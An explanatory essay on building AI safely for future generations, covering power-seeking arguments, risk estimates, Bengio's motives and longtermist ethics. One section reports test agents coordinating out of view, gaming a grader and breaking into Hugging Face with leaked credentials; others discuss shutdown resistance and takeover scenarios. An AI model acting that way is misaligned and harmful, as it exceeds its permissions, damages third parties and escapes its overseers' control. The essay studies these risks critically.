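# Building AI Safely for Future Generations

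## What does it mean to build AI safely for future generations?

Building AI safely for future generations means developing very powerful artificial intelligence in a way that leaves today's children, and the people who come after them, alive and in charge of their own affairs. The phrase is used mostly by safety advocates, who are researchers, campaigners and company leaders who argue publicly that advanced AI needs stronger precautions. They disagree about many things, including whether anyone should build the most powerful systems, but they use the same few terms in nearly everything they write.

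Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it. *The Problem* (2024), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts that AI progress will not pause at the human level, partly because it has passed that level quickly before. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the idea of superintelligence itself. He argues that intelligence is not one quantity that grows from animals to people to machines; any mind is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that the worry requires very little theory, because GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary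 sense, later models will improve on GPT-6, and at some point they will surpass people. Pinker is right that no system will be omniscient, but a system could fall well short of omniscience and still outdo humans at most things.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large part of humanity; the researchers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley set the threshold at 5 billion deaths. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A global catastrophe is not necessarily existential, since the survivors of a plague that killed 5 billion people might rebuild. Humanity could also lose its long-term potential without a global catastrophe, for example under a worldwide dictatorship that killed comparatively few people but that nobody could ever remove.

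### Why the wrong goals could be dangerous

If engineers give a capable AI system a main goal and a list of prohibitions that make the goal hard to reach, the system will tend to find ways to follow the wording of the rules while defeating their purpose. Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, compares this to lawyers looking for loopholes, and expects a superintelligence to find more of them than any lawyer. Engineers would struggle to spot the problem in advance because they design how a modern system learns, not what it ends up doing. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, as do money, computers and influence, so even without malice the system has a reason to resist people who might turn it off. If it is far more capable than they are, they may lose. MIRI's researchers expect that building superintelligence with anything like today's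 methods would lead to human extinction.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this reasoning moves much too fast. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) starts from Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful goal-directed AI and will have strong incentives to do so. He also holds that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. On his account, some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans, and this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe.

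Carlsmith's argument relies heavily on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for nearly any goal. Thorstad agrees that power is useful but denies that this determines what an agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Carlsmith's argument requires a wide range of AI systems to want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it, a far stronger claim than the one people usually defend.

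Thorstad concedes that some misalignment is almost certain, but this doesn't mean bad training will produce such systems, since an AI that cares slightly too much about green tea is also misaligned. The documented failures are real but small. Researchers rewarded one simple agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head. Another simple agent learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer cures. When Thorstad put the plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

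Alexander Turner and colleagues published a mathematical version in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on which state it is in. The power of a state is roughly the value of the best the agent could do from there, averaged over all the rewards it might have. They proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer, under "most" ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself. An agent that values shutdown at 3, and nothing else above 2, will switch itself off, but most shuffles of those numbers produce an agent that avoids shutdown.

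Thorstad objects to the theorem on three grounds. First, it concerns resistance to shutdown, while the open question is whether the system would want to disempower anyone in the first place. Second, it proves too much. If the shutdown state were replaced with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave, the same reasoning would imply that most agents should enter. If a clever agent would refuse to enter, then counting options tells us little about shutdown either. Third, shuffled values are not values the agent could easily have had. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the values he assigns to those two acts would make him a robber, but nothing in his upbringing made that swap likely.

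That last complaint looks right to the extent that training steers a system's values rather than setting them at random. The two sides dispute how well it steers them. Thorstad also claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish their conclusion. He wants a strong argument before governments act on a fear this large, whereas Bengio, given the stakes, wants strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to fear. A rogue system is also only one route to disaster. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would confer and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to develop. Thorstad's objections don't address that danger.

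### The attack on Hugging Face

GPT-4o's answer about tumours is evidence of what a model will say, but much of the debate in 2026 goes back to some evidence that emerged that July of what models will do.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which work through long tasks on their own, with some of the usual safeguards off. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed-off virtual computer, break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks turned out to be impossible.

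On 8 July a stuck agent left a request for help in the folder names of a software store that other agents could read, and they found it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of that AI-testing nonprofit and a colleague from Redwood Research. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings. But they wrongly believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to fool it. This search led about 700 of them to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July they used leaked credentials and previously unknown security flaws to break into its production systems.

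OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its part in the attack two days later. Its August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the attack as a "warning shot" and adds that the agents' actions did not improve their score. In the longer technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Staff had seen agents using an earlier message board in May, and on 27 June the people on call advised that the test run did not have to stop. The METR team's figures are approximate because the team had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on AI tools, which it describes as often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

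The agents' recorded reasoning matters most to the disagreement with Thorstad. Some agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and joined in anyway. So a model can know the right answer and still do the wrong thing when it is trying hard to pass a test, which weakens the reassurance Thorstad takes from GPT-4o. But this does not supply the step he says is missing, since METR's investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader. Paul Christiano (2026), who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until this year, says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. Yet he too says that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

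### How large do advocates say the risk is?

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay published in TIME on 3 October, Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks human actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, he argues that a superintelligence would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. He adds that AI companies deliberately train for something very close to these skills.

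Irving says his figure isn't precise. In remarks that the news site Glavred picked up from the Express, in *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, he said that some years ago he settled on "10–90%", couldn't narrow the range, and decided the honest thing was to take the middle. His 50% therefore mostly reflects that he can't rule out either outcome. Christiano also puts the odds at roughly 50%, but for an AI takeover, and only if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found the field, has at different times said 10% within 20 years and more than 50%, both quoted by MIRI, and 10–20%, the figure in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

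The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports an estimate less than a hundredth of Irving's, a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of the century. It comes from a study whose participants included 89 "superforecasters", people with a better than average record of prediction. A group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance, but for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200.

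These people had no past cases to count, so they relied on arguments like the ones above and a sense of how fast the technology is moving. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, but she mainly concludes that we can learn little about the world from predictions this scattered. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and blames the AI industry for the extinction story. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that Irving wants the industry to pause. Véliz's point is harder to dismiss, but it gives us as much reason to doubt confident reassurance as to doubt confident predictions of doom.

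### Whose interests are at stake?

"Future generations" covers both today's children and people not yet born, but leaves out adults alive now. If a superintelligence killed everyone in 2035, adults and children would both lose the rest of their lives, and the children would lose more years. People who would have been born later would never exist, so they would lose nothing in that sense, which raises the question of whether their absence counts as a loss at all.

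On the person-affecting view, in the simple form that matters for this debate, only the interests of people who exist now count. For example, if a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, they wrong nobody, and their decision is worse for no one.

The impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may or may not come to exist, depending on our choices. For example, if a hundred people on one island live long, contented lives and leave no descendants, and a second island is the same except that a hundred equally contented people follow them, the second island's history is better on this view. When the same reasoning is applied to all of humanity's possible descendants, the stakes become enormous. This is why the view matters so much to longtermism, the position that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Thorstad notes that some philosophers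 reject this last step of the AI argument and deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe.

Adults and today's children count under both views. The views differ only on whether people not yet born also count, so it is important to know when the danger is expected to arrive.

### How far away is "long-term"?

A child born in 2026 will be one or two in March 2028, the date by which OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, according to *Research acceleration* (September 2026). In an interview with Tom Reed, Irving thought superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, though he said it might take 10 to 20 and hopes it will. The child would be a toddler on the shorter timeline and a schoolchild or young adult on the longer one.

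Even the cautious forecasts for artificial general intelligence fall within this child's lifetime. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, using a demanding definition of AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That date assumes most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The child will be 23 or 24 in 2050 and about 74 at the end of the century, where the 0.38% estimate stops.

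These dates are for different milestones, so they shouldn't be compared as rival predictions of one event. An automated researcher would speed up AI development, general intelligence in the institute's sense would match very good professionals, and superintelligence would far surpass them. Any of them could arrive without a catastrophe. OpenAI's date is also a company target, not a forecast. But almost none of these dates is remote. A child born next year, who is part of a future generation today, would be about 23 in 2050. The risk is long-term because of how long its consequences would last.

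## Why do safety advocates speak of their own children?

Some safety advocates say their children made them act. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, gives the fullest account. He shared the Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for work that underlies today's AI, and he spent most of his career trying to make AI more capable.

### How Bengio changed his mind

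In 2019, long before he began to worry about AI, Bengio read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. He recalled in a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, that he understood Russell's reasoning intellectually but didn't take in what it meant for him or his career. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, so he expected society to benefit from AI well before it became dangerous.

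OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but over the next month or two it impressed him more and more. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. His grandson was 20 months old when he wrote the essay, so on the new estimate the boy would be between about 7 and 22 when such AI arrived. A danger centuries away wouldn't threaten his grandson, so the shorter estimate explains part of what Bengio credits to his family.

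In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk from April 2025, Yoshua Bengio said he didn't take the arguments about AI risk seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, and realised they might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He put the change down to "love, not fear". In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he explained why it took an emotion to move him. He was working on making AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work, and he says that feeling mattered far more to him than money. He takes from Buddhism the idea that reason alone is usually too weak to overcome an emotion that pushes you the wrong way, so you need another emotion to counter it.

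Bengio's story about his children doesn't flatter him. In it, he effectively admits that he, one of the most cited scientists alive, avoided an argument for years because he liked his job. That is a reason to doubt that he mentions his children for effect, though he does believe that talking about jobs, or about what AI does to children, is how to catch the public's attention.

Bengio's love for his children also explains only why he started looking into the risks. Loving your children doesn't make you better informed about neural networks, and it could easily make you overrate a threat to them. In 2023, Bengio accepted that biases probably still affected his thinking. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that critics dismiss safety advocates' beliefs in much the same way, by saying they have read too much science fiction. How Bengio tested his worry therefore matters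 more than the feeling behind it. Hoping to be reassured, he talked to people who thought things would be fine, but they didn't convince him. This was a reasonable check, although he judged their answers himself.

*AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Bengio's optimism rose "by a big margin" in a year, because he now thinks he knows how to build AI without hidden goals. So love for his children hasn't kept him pessimistic. But his optimism comes from his own research, and his theory is that scientists should be most suspicious of feeling hopeful about their own work. He admits that few others who worry about catastrophic risk share his confidence.

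### The car on the mountain road

In *Introducing LawZero*, the announcement of his nonprofit research organisation, Bengio compares AI development to driving up a beautiful, unfamiliar mountain road with the people he loves. The fog is thick, and there are no signs or guardrails. Companies and countries speed up because an incredible prize may await whoever reaches the top first, but a car that takes a bend too fast could end up in a ditch or go over a cliff. His children, his grandchild, his students and "many others" are in the car with him, and he asks his listeners who is in the car with them. He had used the same image in an April 2025 TED talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, which he opened with a memory of his small son Patrick sounding out "pa" over a set of letter blocks.

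Bengio compares building AI to driving up a road in fog, where the fog is our ignorance of what these systems will do. If the car goes over the cliff, the passengers go with the driver, although they have no control over the car. Bengio adds that he is moved by love for all children, "with whose future we are currently playing Russian Roulette". The two images don't fit together very well. A roulette player knows the odds and gains nothing useful from pulling the trigger, whereas the driver can't see the odds and has a good reason to want to reach the top. The drive is closer to what Bengio believes, because he expects great benefits from AI and declines to put a number on the danger.

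### Other advocates

By 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had spent some 20 years trying to get people in the industry to take the danger of AI seriously, so his concern did not begin with a child. His essay for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), calls for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that if governments agreed to it, he and his partner would hold each other and say there was now a chance that "maybe Nina will live". He also thought that policymakers would go that far only if they realised that their own children would die otherwise.

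The laboratory employees who spoke out in 2026 gave other reasons, none of which depends on having children. Jacob Coxon, who is 27, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His departure differed from earlier ones because important staff still at the company publicly endorsed the warning, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One of them was Evan Hubinger, a safety executive, who put the risk that AI kills all humans over the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* quotes the February resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, the former head of Anthropic's safeguards research, who wrote about how hard it is to let values govern actions. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that people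 must coordinate to slow the race "to survive", according to Shivam in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

A family can also be a reason to keep quiet. Bengio says that many of his students broadly agree the technology is dangerous, but then think about their careers, their families and the need for a good salary. He would like them to think about the world their children will live in, though they could answer that they need the salary to house their children now.

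### The parental argument

Bengio and Yudkowsky tell stories rather than list premises, but the reasoning behind the stories is roughly this:

1. Parents owe their children protection over a whole lifetime.
2. AI development puts a non-negligible risk of catastrophe within that lifetime.
3. People can reduce the risk at a bearable cost.
4. So parents have reason to demand that they reduce it.

If parents buried drums of poison under the garden when their daughter was small, knowing the drums would leak decades later, they would have wronged her, even though a woman of 40 can look after herself and her parents don't normally owe her much protection. The argument also works with a weaker claim than a duty of lifelong protection, that parents should protect children from dangers the children can't deal with themselves. If Irving is right that the next two to ten years will decide the outcome,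 a child born in 2026 will be ten at most when that happens and will never have voted.

One parent can do very little about this. Bengio answers that each person should do whatever helps, even slightly, such as talking to other people and to their elected representatives. That seems fair, as long as nobody concludes that a parent should neglect a child to campaign for her future.

The claim that AI is risky has to rest on evidence about AI, not on advocates' love for their children. Bengio says that he may be wrong and that everything may turn out fine. Wiblin recalled that he gave a 20% chance of doom in 2023, but he now refuses to give a figure because there is no data from which to calculate one. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, doesn't think today's systems pose catastrophic risks. But his objection covers only today's systems, and a child born now will live alongside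 whatever people build over the next 70 or 80 years. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is about one in 260, and few parents would put a child on a plane with those odds of crashing.

Bengio borrows a story about the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard to explain how someone can be unsure and still act. In 1939 Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought it was conservative to play that down, while Szilard thought it was conservative to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio wants scientists to follow Fermi in avoiding claims they can't support, but he wants decision-makers to take precautions, as Szilard did.

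### Is a 1% risk always unacceptable?

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he wants his children to have a future and a democracy to live in, and that "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" is not acceptable to him. A general rule against 1% risks would forbid a lot of good parenting. Parents agree to dangerous operations when the illness is worse, and they let their children travel by car even though the lifetime chance of dying on the road isn't trivial. Later in the interview he says he'll be unhappy with any probability of catastrophe unless it is something like 10^-20, or one in a hundred billion billion, and it's hard to think of a powerful technology that would meet that standard.

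One reply is that the scale is different, since a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth means more than 80 million deaths on average. Another is that we couldn't recover. Engineers can redesign a car after a crash, but Yudkowsky points out that if people get superhuman AI wrong on the first try, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Both replies are good reasons for a government to treat AI differently from road safety, but they are less useful to a parent, because a son's death in a car crash is just as complete and permanent for his mother as his death in a global catastrophe.

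The parental argument is stronger when it rests on the lack of consent. Parents who agree to a child's operation have some idea of the odds, and the child gets the benefit. Nobody asked parents about the race to superintelligence, and Yudkowsky stresses that the children who would die "did not choose this". This doesn't settle the matter, because people impose risks on each other's children all the time, for instance by driving past schools, and elected governments set the speed limits without asking every parent for permission. But the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, has no federal law regulating AI models, as The Straits Times notes, so the complaint has some force there.

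The 1% remark is probably best read as a statement about how hard people should try. Bengio concludes that they should explore several technical approaches, spend much more on safety research and give companies better incentives. As AI approaches superintelligence, he wants something like 99.999% assurance, but only that a system does not deceive people. Wiblin was willing to run a little more risk overall, because AI might also help reduce other dangers.

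### What counts as a bearable cost?

More research and better incentives would cost little compared with what is at stake. Yudkowsky goes much further: he wants governments to be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that is what it takes to prevent large training runs. A nuclear war would also kill children. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of Yudkowsky's essay, who put the chance of doom at under 20%, replied that the plan is "absolutely insane" at those odds but makes sense if doom is more than 99% likely. In a LessWrong discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, a commenter thought nearly everyone would call the proposals deranged if the risk were about 1% and would support drastic action if it were 50% or more.

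Loving one's children doesn't show which response to AI risk is right. Two parents who love their children equally could demand a bigger research budget or an airstrike, depending on how likely they think a catastrophe is, and nobody can estimate that probability precisely.

It is also unclear whether anyone can yet achieve that reduction in risk. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it stopped. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, says that the world lacks the tools to slow the leading developers together, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. A parent who thinks the risk is only 1% could easily support that effort.

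### What if AI could cure a sick child?

Suppose a passenger in Bengio's car is a very ill girl, and the only hospital is at the top of the mountain. Her parents will want him to drive faster.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sick girl will die within ten years unless rapid AI progress produces a cure, which has a 30% chance of happening if humanity survives. Suppose also that rapid progress has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that slow progress is safe but too late for her. Rapid progress then raises her chance of survival from zero to 27%, but cuts a healthy classmate's from nearly 100% to about 90%. Her parents demand rapid progress and the classmate's parents demand slow progress, though both are trying to protect their own child.

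Safety advocates can reply that we may not have to choose between safety and medical progress. Bengio thinks the system he proposes, which would explain and predict without goals of its own, could speed up research in healthcare. Even Yudkowsky said he might exempt AI trained solely for biology and biotechnology, although he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated the ban. If medical AI can advance separately, the girl's parents have much less reason to want a race. But Bengio is still working towards a proof of concept, and his system may not be ready within the ten years the family has.

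Advocates can also say that a sick child's parents may gamble with her life, since she will otherwise lose it, but not with her classmate's. That seems right only if anyone who delays the cure also owes her parents a justification. By this point the argument is about how to be fair to everybody's children, rather than what parents owe their own.

### Do people without children have a reason to care?

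Childless people have reasons to share these advocates' concern, although a parent's duty to his own children, taken literally, isn't one of them. Coxon's phrase was "our lives", and anyone who hopes to be alive in ten years can share his worry. People also have duties to other people's children. A driver should slow down near a school whether or not his own daughter goes there, and people who build AI have the same duty. Parenthood explains why Bengio finally paid attention, but the danger he describes threatens his students as well as his family.

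The parental argument covers only children who are already alive, as Bengio's grandchild was in 2023. A couple who worry about grandchildren they might have in 2050 need a further argument.

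## How does the argument from people not yet born work?

People who worry about grandchildren not yet born can appeal to an argument about everyone who might ever live:

1. People matter equally whenever they live.
2. The future could hold a very large number of people.
3. Some choices we make now will change whether those people live, or how well.
4. How we develop AI is one of those choices.
5. So people not yet born give us a very strong reason to develop AI safely.

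This argument applies the usual case for longtermism to AI. 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism* builds the general case from the claims about equality, numbers and influence, then names advanced AI as one of the three biggest extinction risks, along with nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Strong longtermism goes further and holds that what matters most about the choices we make now is how they affect the far future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend it in *The case for strong longtermism*, where the far future means everything after some distant date, say 100 years from now. They argue that in the most important decisions we face, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good after that date than before it.

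That is a claim about what would be best, and we aren't always obliged to do what is best. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we ought to help when the stakes are enormous and we would have to give up comparatively little, much as people accept unusual sacrifices in wartime. It's less clear how much we ought to do. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney say the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is true.

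### Does it matter when someone lives?

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. He asked whether it makes a moral difference that the child doesn't exist yet. Most people think it doesn't. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, state the general principle that an event's moral importance does not depend on when it happens.

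Economists often count future benefits for less than present ones. Some of their reasons are uncontroversial, for instance that a benefit due in 2300 may never arrive. But some economists also apply a "pure time preference", which counts a benefit for less simply because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today would matter as much as about 145 deaths in 500 years, or about 21,000 deaths in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest rate would defeat their argument. They also say that moral philosophers almost universally reject pure time preference, while economists are more divided. In a survey of academic economists who specialise in the subject, 38% agreed that the rate should be zero. The philosophers seem right, because a mother who loses her son in 2500 won't grieve less because of the date.

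Equality across time doesn't require anyone to love a stranger's child in 2500 as much as their own. Parents care more about their own daughter than about the girl next door without thinking that girl's life is worth less.

In Parfit's story, though, the child would have walked through the wood unharmed if Parfit had buried the broken glass. So the story gives us a reason not to injure people who will exist, but no reason to make sure that anyone exists.

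### How many people could there be?

Nobody knows how many people will be born in the future, but the number could be very large. *Homo sapiens* has existed for over 200,000 years, and a typical mammal species lasts between half a million and 6 million years. In Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, humanity stays on Earth for another million years, or 10,000 centuries, with 10 billion lives in each century. That comes to 100 trillion people, about a thousand for every person who has lived so far.

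Their two larger estimates come from small chances of much bigger futures. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that people settle the solar system and have 10^27 descendants there would add 10^18 people to the expected total. An expected total is an average over all possible futures, weighted by probability, so the largest future that anyone takes seriously tends to account for most of it.

| Greaves and MacAskill's estimate | What could produce it | Expected future lives | Value of a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk |
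|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | A million years on Earth | 10^14 | 100 million lives |
| Low | A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system | 10^18 | 1 trillion lives |
| Main | Some chance of wider space settlement or conscious machines | 10^24 | 1 quintillion lives |

The last column is simple multiplication. Suppose a policy lowers the chance that humanity dies out this century from 1% to 0.9999%, a reduction of one in a million. If 100 trillion people will live if we avoid extinction this century, the policy saves a millionth of them on average, which is 100 million people. But the policy almost certainly won't change whether humanity survives.

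Thorstad doubts the population figures too, because fertility tends to fall below replacement as countries get richer. In *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that low fertility can't last forever, since natural selection will eventually favour people who want more children. That could take a very long time, but the restricted estimate covers a million years.

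### Can we affect people that far away?

Most of what we do today will make no predictable difference to anyone in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill accept this, but look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, which the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. Extinction is the clearest example. If the world could soon enter such a state, and we can change the odds of that, then the effects of our actions don't fade as they usually do.

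Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. At today's population, the second war would kill only about 80 million more people than the first, but Parfit thought it would be many times worse. Survivors of the first war could rebuild over the following centuries, but if everyone died, none of the people who might have lived later would be born.

AI could produce more than one persistent state. Greaves and MacAskill describe a superintelligence that takes over the world to pursue its own aims and either eliminates people or permanently suppresses them. They also describe a dictator whose country builds superintelligence first. Today, even the most secure dictator relies on soldiers and police who might turn on him, and he eventually dies. A dictator with superintelligence could use an AI army and police force, then hand power to an AI successor that shares his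 goals and never ages. Billions of people might live under such a regime for as long as civilisation lasted.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He put the risk from natural causes such as asteroids at one in 10,000 over the next century, and the risk from climate change at one in 1,000. He attributed much of the rest to engineered diseases and misaligned AI.

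Greaves and MacAskill test whether this should change how we spend money by comparing AI safety with mosquito nets, which save a life for around $4,000. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes, lowering the chance by one in 100,000. On the restricted estimate, that would save a billion lives on average, at $1 each.

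AI safety matters a great deal to the cautious version of Greaves and MacAskill's case. On the restricted estimate, $100 saves 0.025 lives if spent on nets, about 0.02 if spent on pandemic preparedness, and 0.00003 if spent on finding the remaining large asteroids. Of their examples, only AI safety clearly beats nets, but it also has the weakest data, and they say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for its cost-effectiveness. They also call the neglect of the problem crucial to their argument. When they wrote in 2021, the only major foundation focused on it was spending less than $30 million a year.

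### Would a long delay be worth it?

If the future could be so good, we might want to reach it as fast as possible. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered a cluster of galaxies with roughly 10^13 stars and supposed that each star could support 10 billion people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the cluster loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner, even though these numbers seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas we could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. He concluded that, for a utilitarian who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

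To see roughly where that figure comes from, suppose a successful civilisation would last a billion years, with each year as good as any other. A 1% chance of losing all billion years is as bad, on average, as losing 10 million years for certain. On the same assumption, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than one in 100 million.

This comparison leaves out the people who die while everyone waits. The girl who needs a cure within ten years gets nothing from a safer future a million years from now, and someone who counts only living people has to weigh her death against the risk to everyone else. Bostrom's answer works because people not yet born far outnumber her, so it depends on whether it would be a loss if they never existed.

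### Is anyone worse off for never existing?

On a person-affecting view, the deaths of everyone alive would be terrible, but the loss of the centuries that would have followed would not make the outcome any worse. Someone who holds this view can accept every figure in the table and still deny that the last column measures anything worth saving.

Defenders of the impersonal view can give the example of a couple who know that any child they conceive will live for a few years in constant agony. Almost everyone thinks the couple have a strong reason not to conceive, although the child doesn't exist yet. If a possible child's misery can count against creating her, it seems odd that a possible child's happiness can't count in favour. But if the couple go ahead, there will be a suffering child who can complain, whereas a happy child who was never conceived can't. People who find that difference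 decisive won't be persuaded by the argument from extinction, and it's hard to show that they are mistaken.

Greaves and MacAskill's argument doesn't depend entirely on that dispute. A large population would exist with or without a permanent tyranny, but the tyranny would affect how well those people live. You can think it is bad for billions of people to live without freedom even if you don't think creating happy people is good. The objection from never existing therefore applies to extinction but not to tyranny, unless the person making it counts only people who are alive now. An AI takeover is harder to classify. If the AI killed everyone and filled the galaxy with machines, whether anyone remained who could be badly off would depend on whether those machines could feel.

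### What if our choices change who is born?

The argument from tyranny runs into what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations they change who exists.

Suppose a government burns coal for another fifty years instead of switching to clean energy. As a result, people in 2200 endure droughts and floods but still have lives worth living. One of them, Maria, blames the government. But if it had switched, her great-great-grandparents would have taken different jobs and never met, and she wouldn't have been born. The government hasn't made Maria's life worse than it would have been, and the same is true of nearly everyone else alive in 2200. So it seems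 to have damaged the climate for centuries while harming almost none of the people who live with the damage.

A citizen of the permanent tyranny is in Maria's position, because that citizen would not have existed if the dictator had lost. So this objection does apply to lasting harm.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the non-identity objection proves too much. Nearly all the expected damage from climate change falls on people who aren't born yet, and any serious climate policy changes who they will be. If non-identity cancelled our duties to them, governments would have almost no reason to protect their welfare, which is clearly false. That reply seems right, though it doesn't settle which principle is correct.

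One option is to compare positions instead of particular people. If whoever lives in 2200 will do better under one policy than another, that could be a reason to choose it, even if the two policies lead to different people being born. Greaves and MacAskill note that such views tend to reach the same conclusions as utilitarianism about the AI catastrophes they discuss. But comparing positions doesn't help with extinction, because an empty world has no positions to compare. Someone persuaded by Maria's case has a reason to prevent a permanent tyranny, but still needs the impersonal view to count the people who would never be born because of extinction.

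### Should we act on tiny probabilities?

Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million people on average, but if you take it, the thousand will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Most of us would save the thousand, and philosophers call a theory that requires the gamble "fanatical". Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

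Refusing such gambles has drawbacks too. Imagine a long series of bets that starts with a guaranteed benefit, where each later bet has a very slightly lower chance of winning than the one before and a vastly larger prize. Every step looks like an improvement, yet the series ends at a minute chance of something enormous. To avoid that end, you have to refuse one of the steps, turning down an arbitrarily larger prize because of a barely noticeable drop in the odds. Greaves and MacAskill take this argument from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, and tentatively conclude that the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism may be too great.

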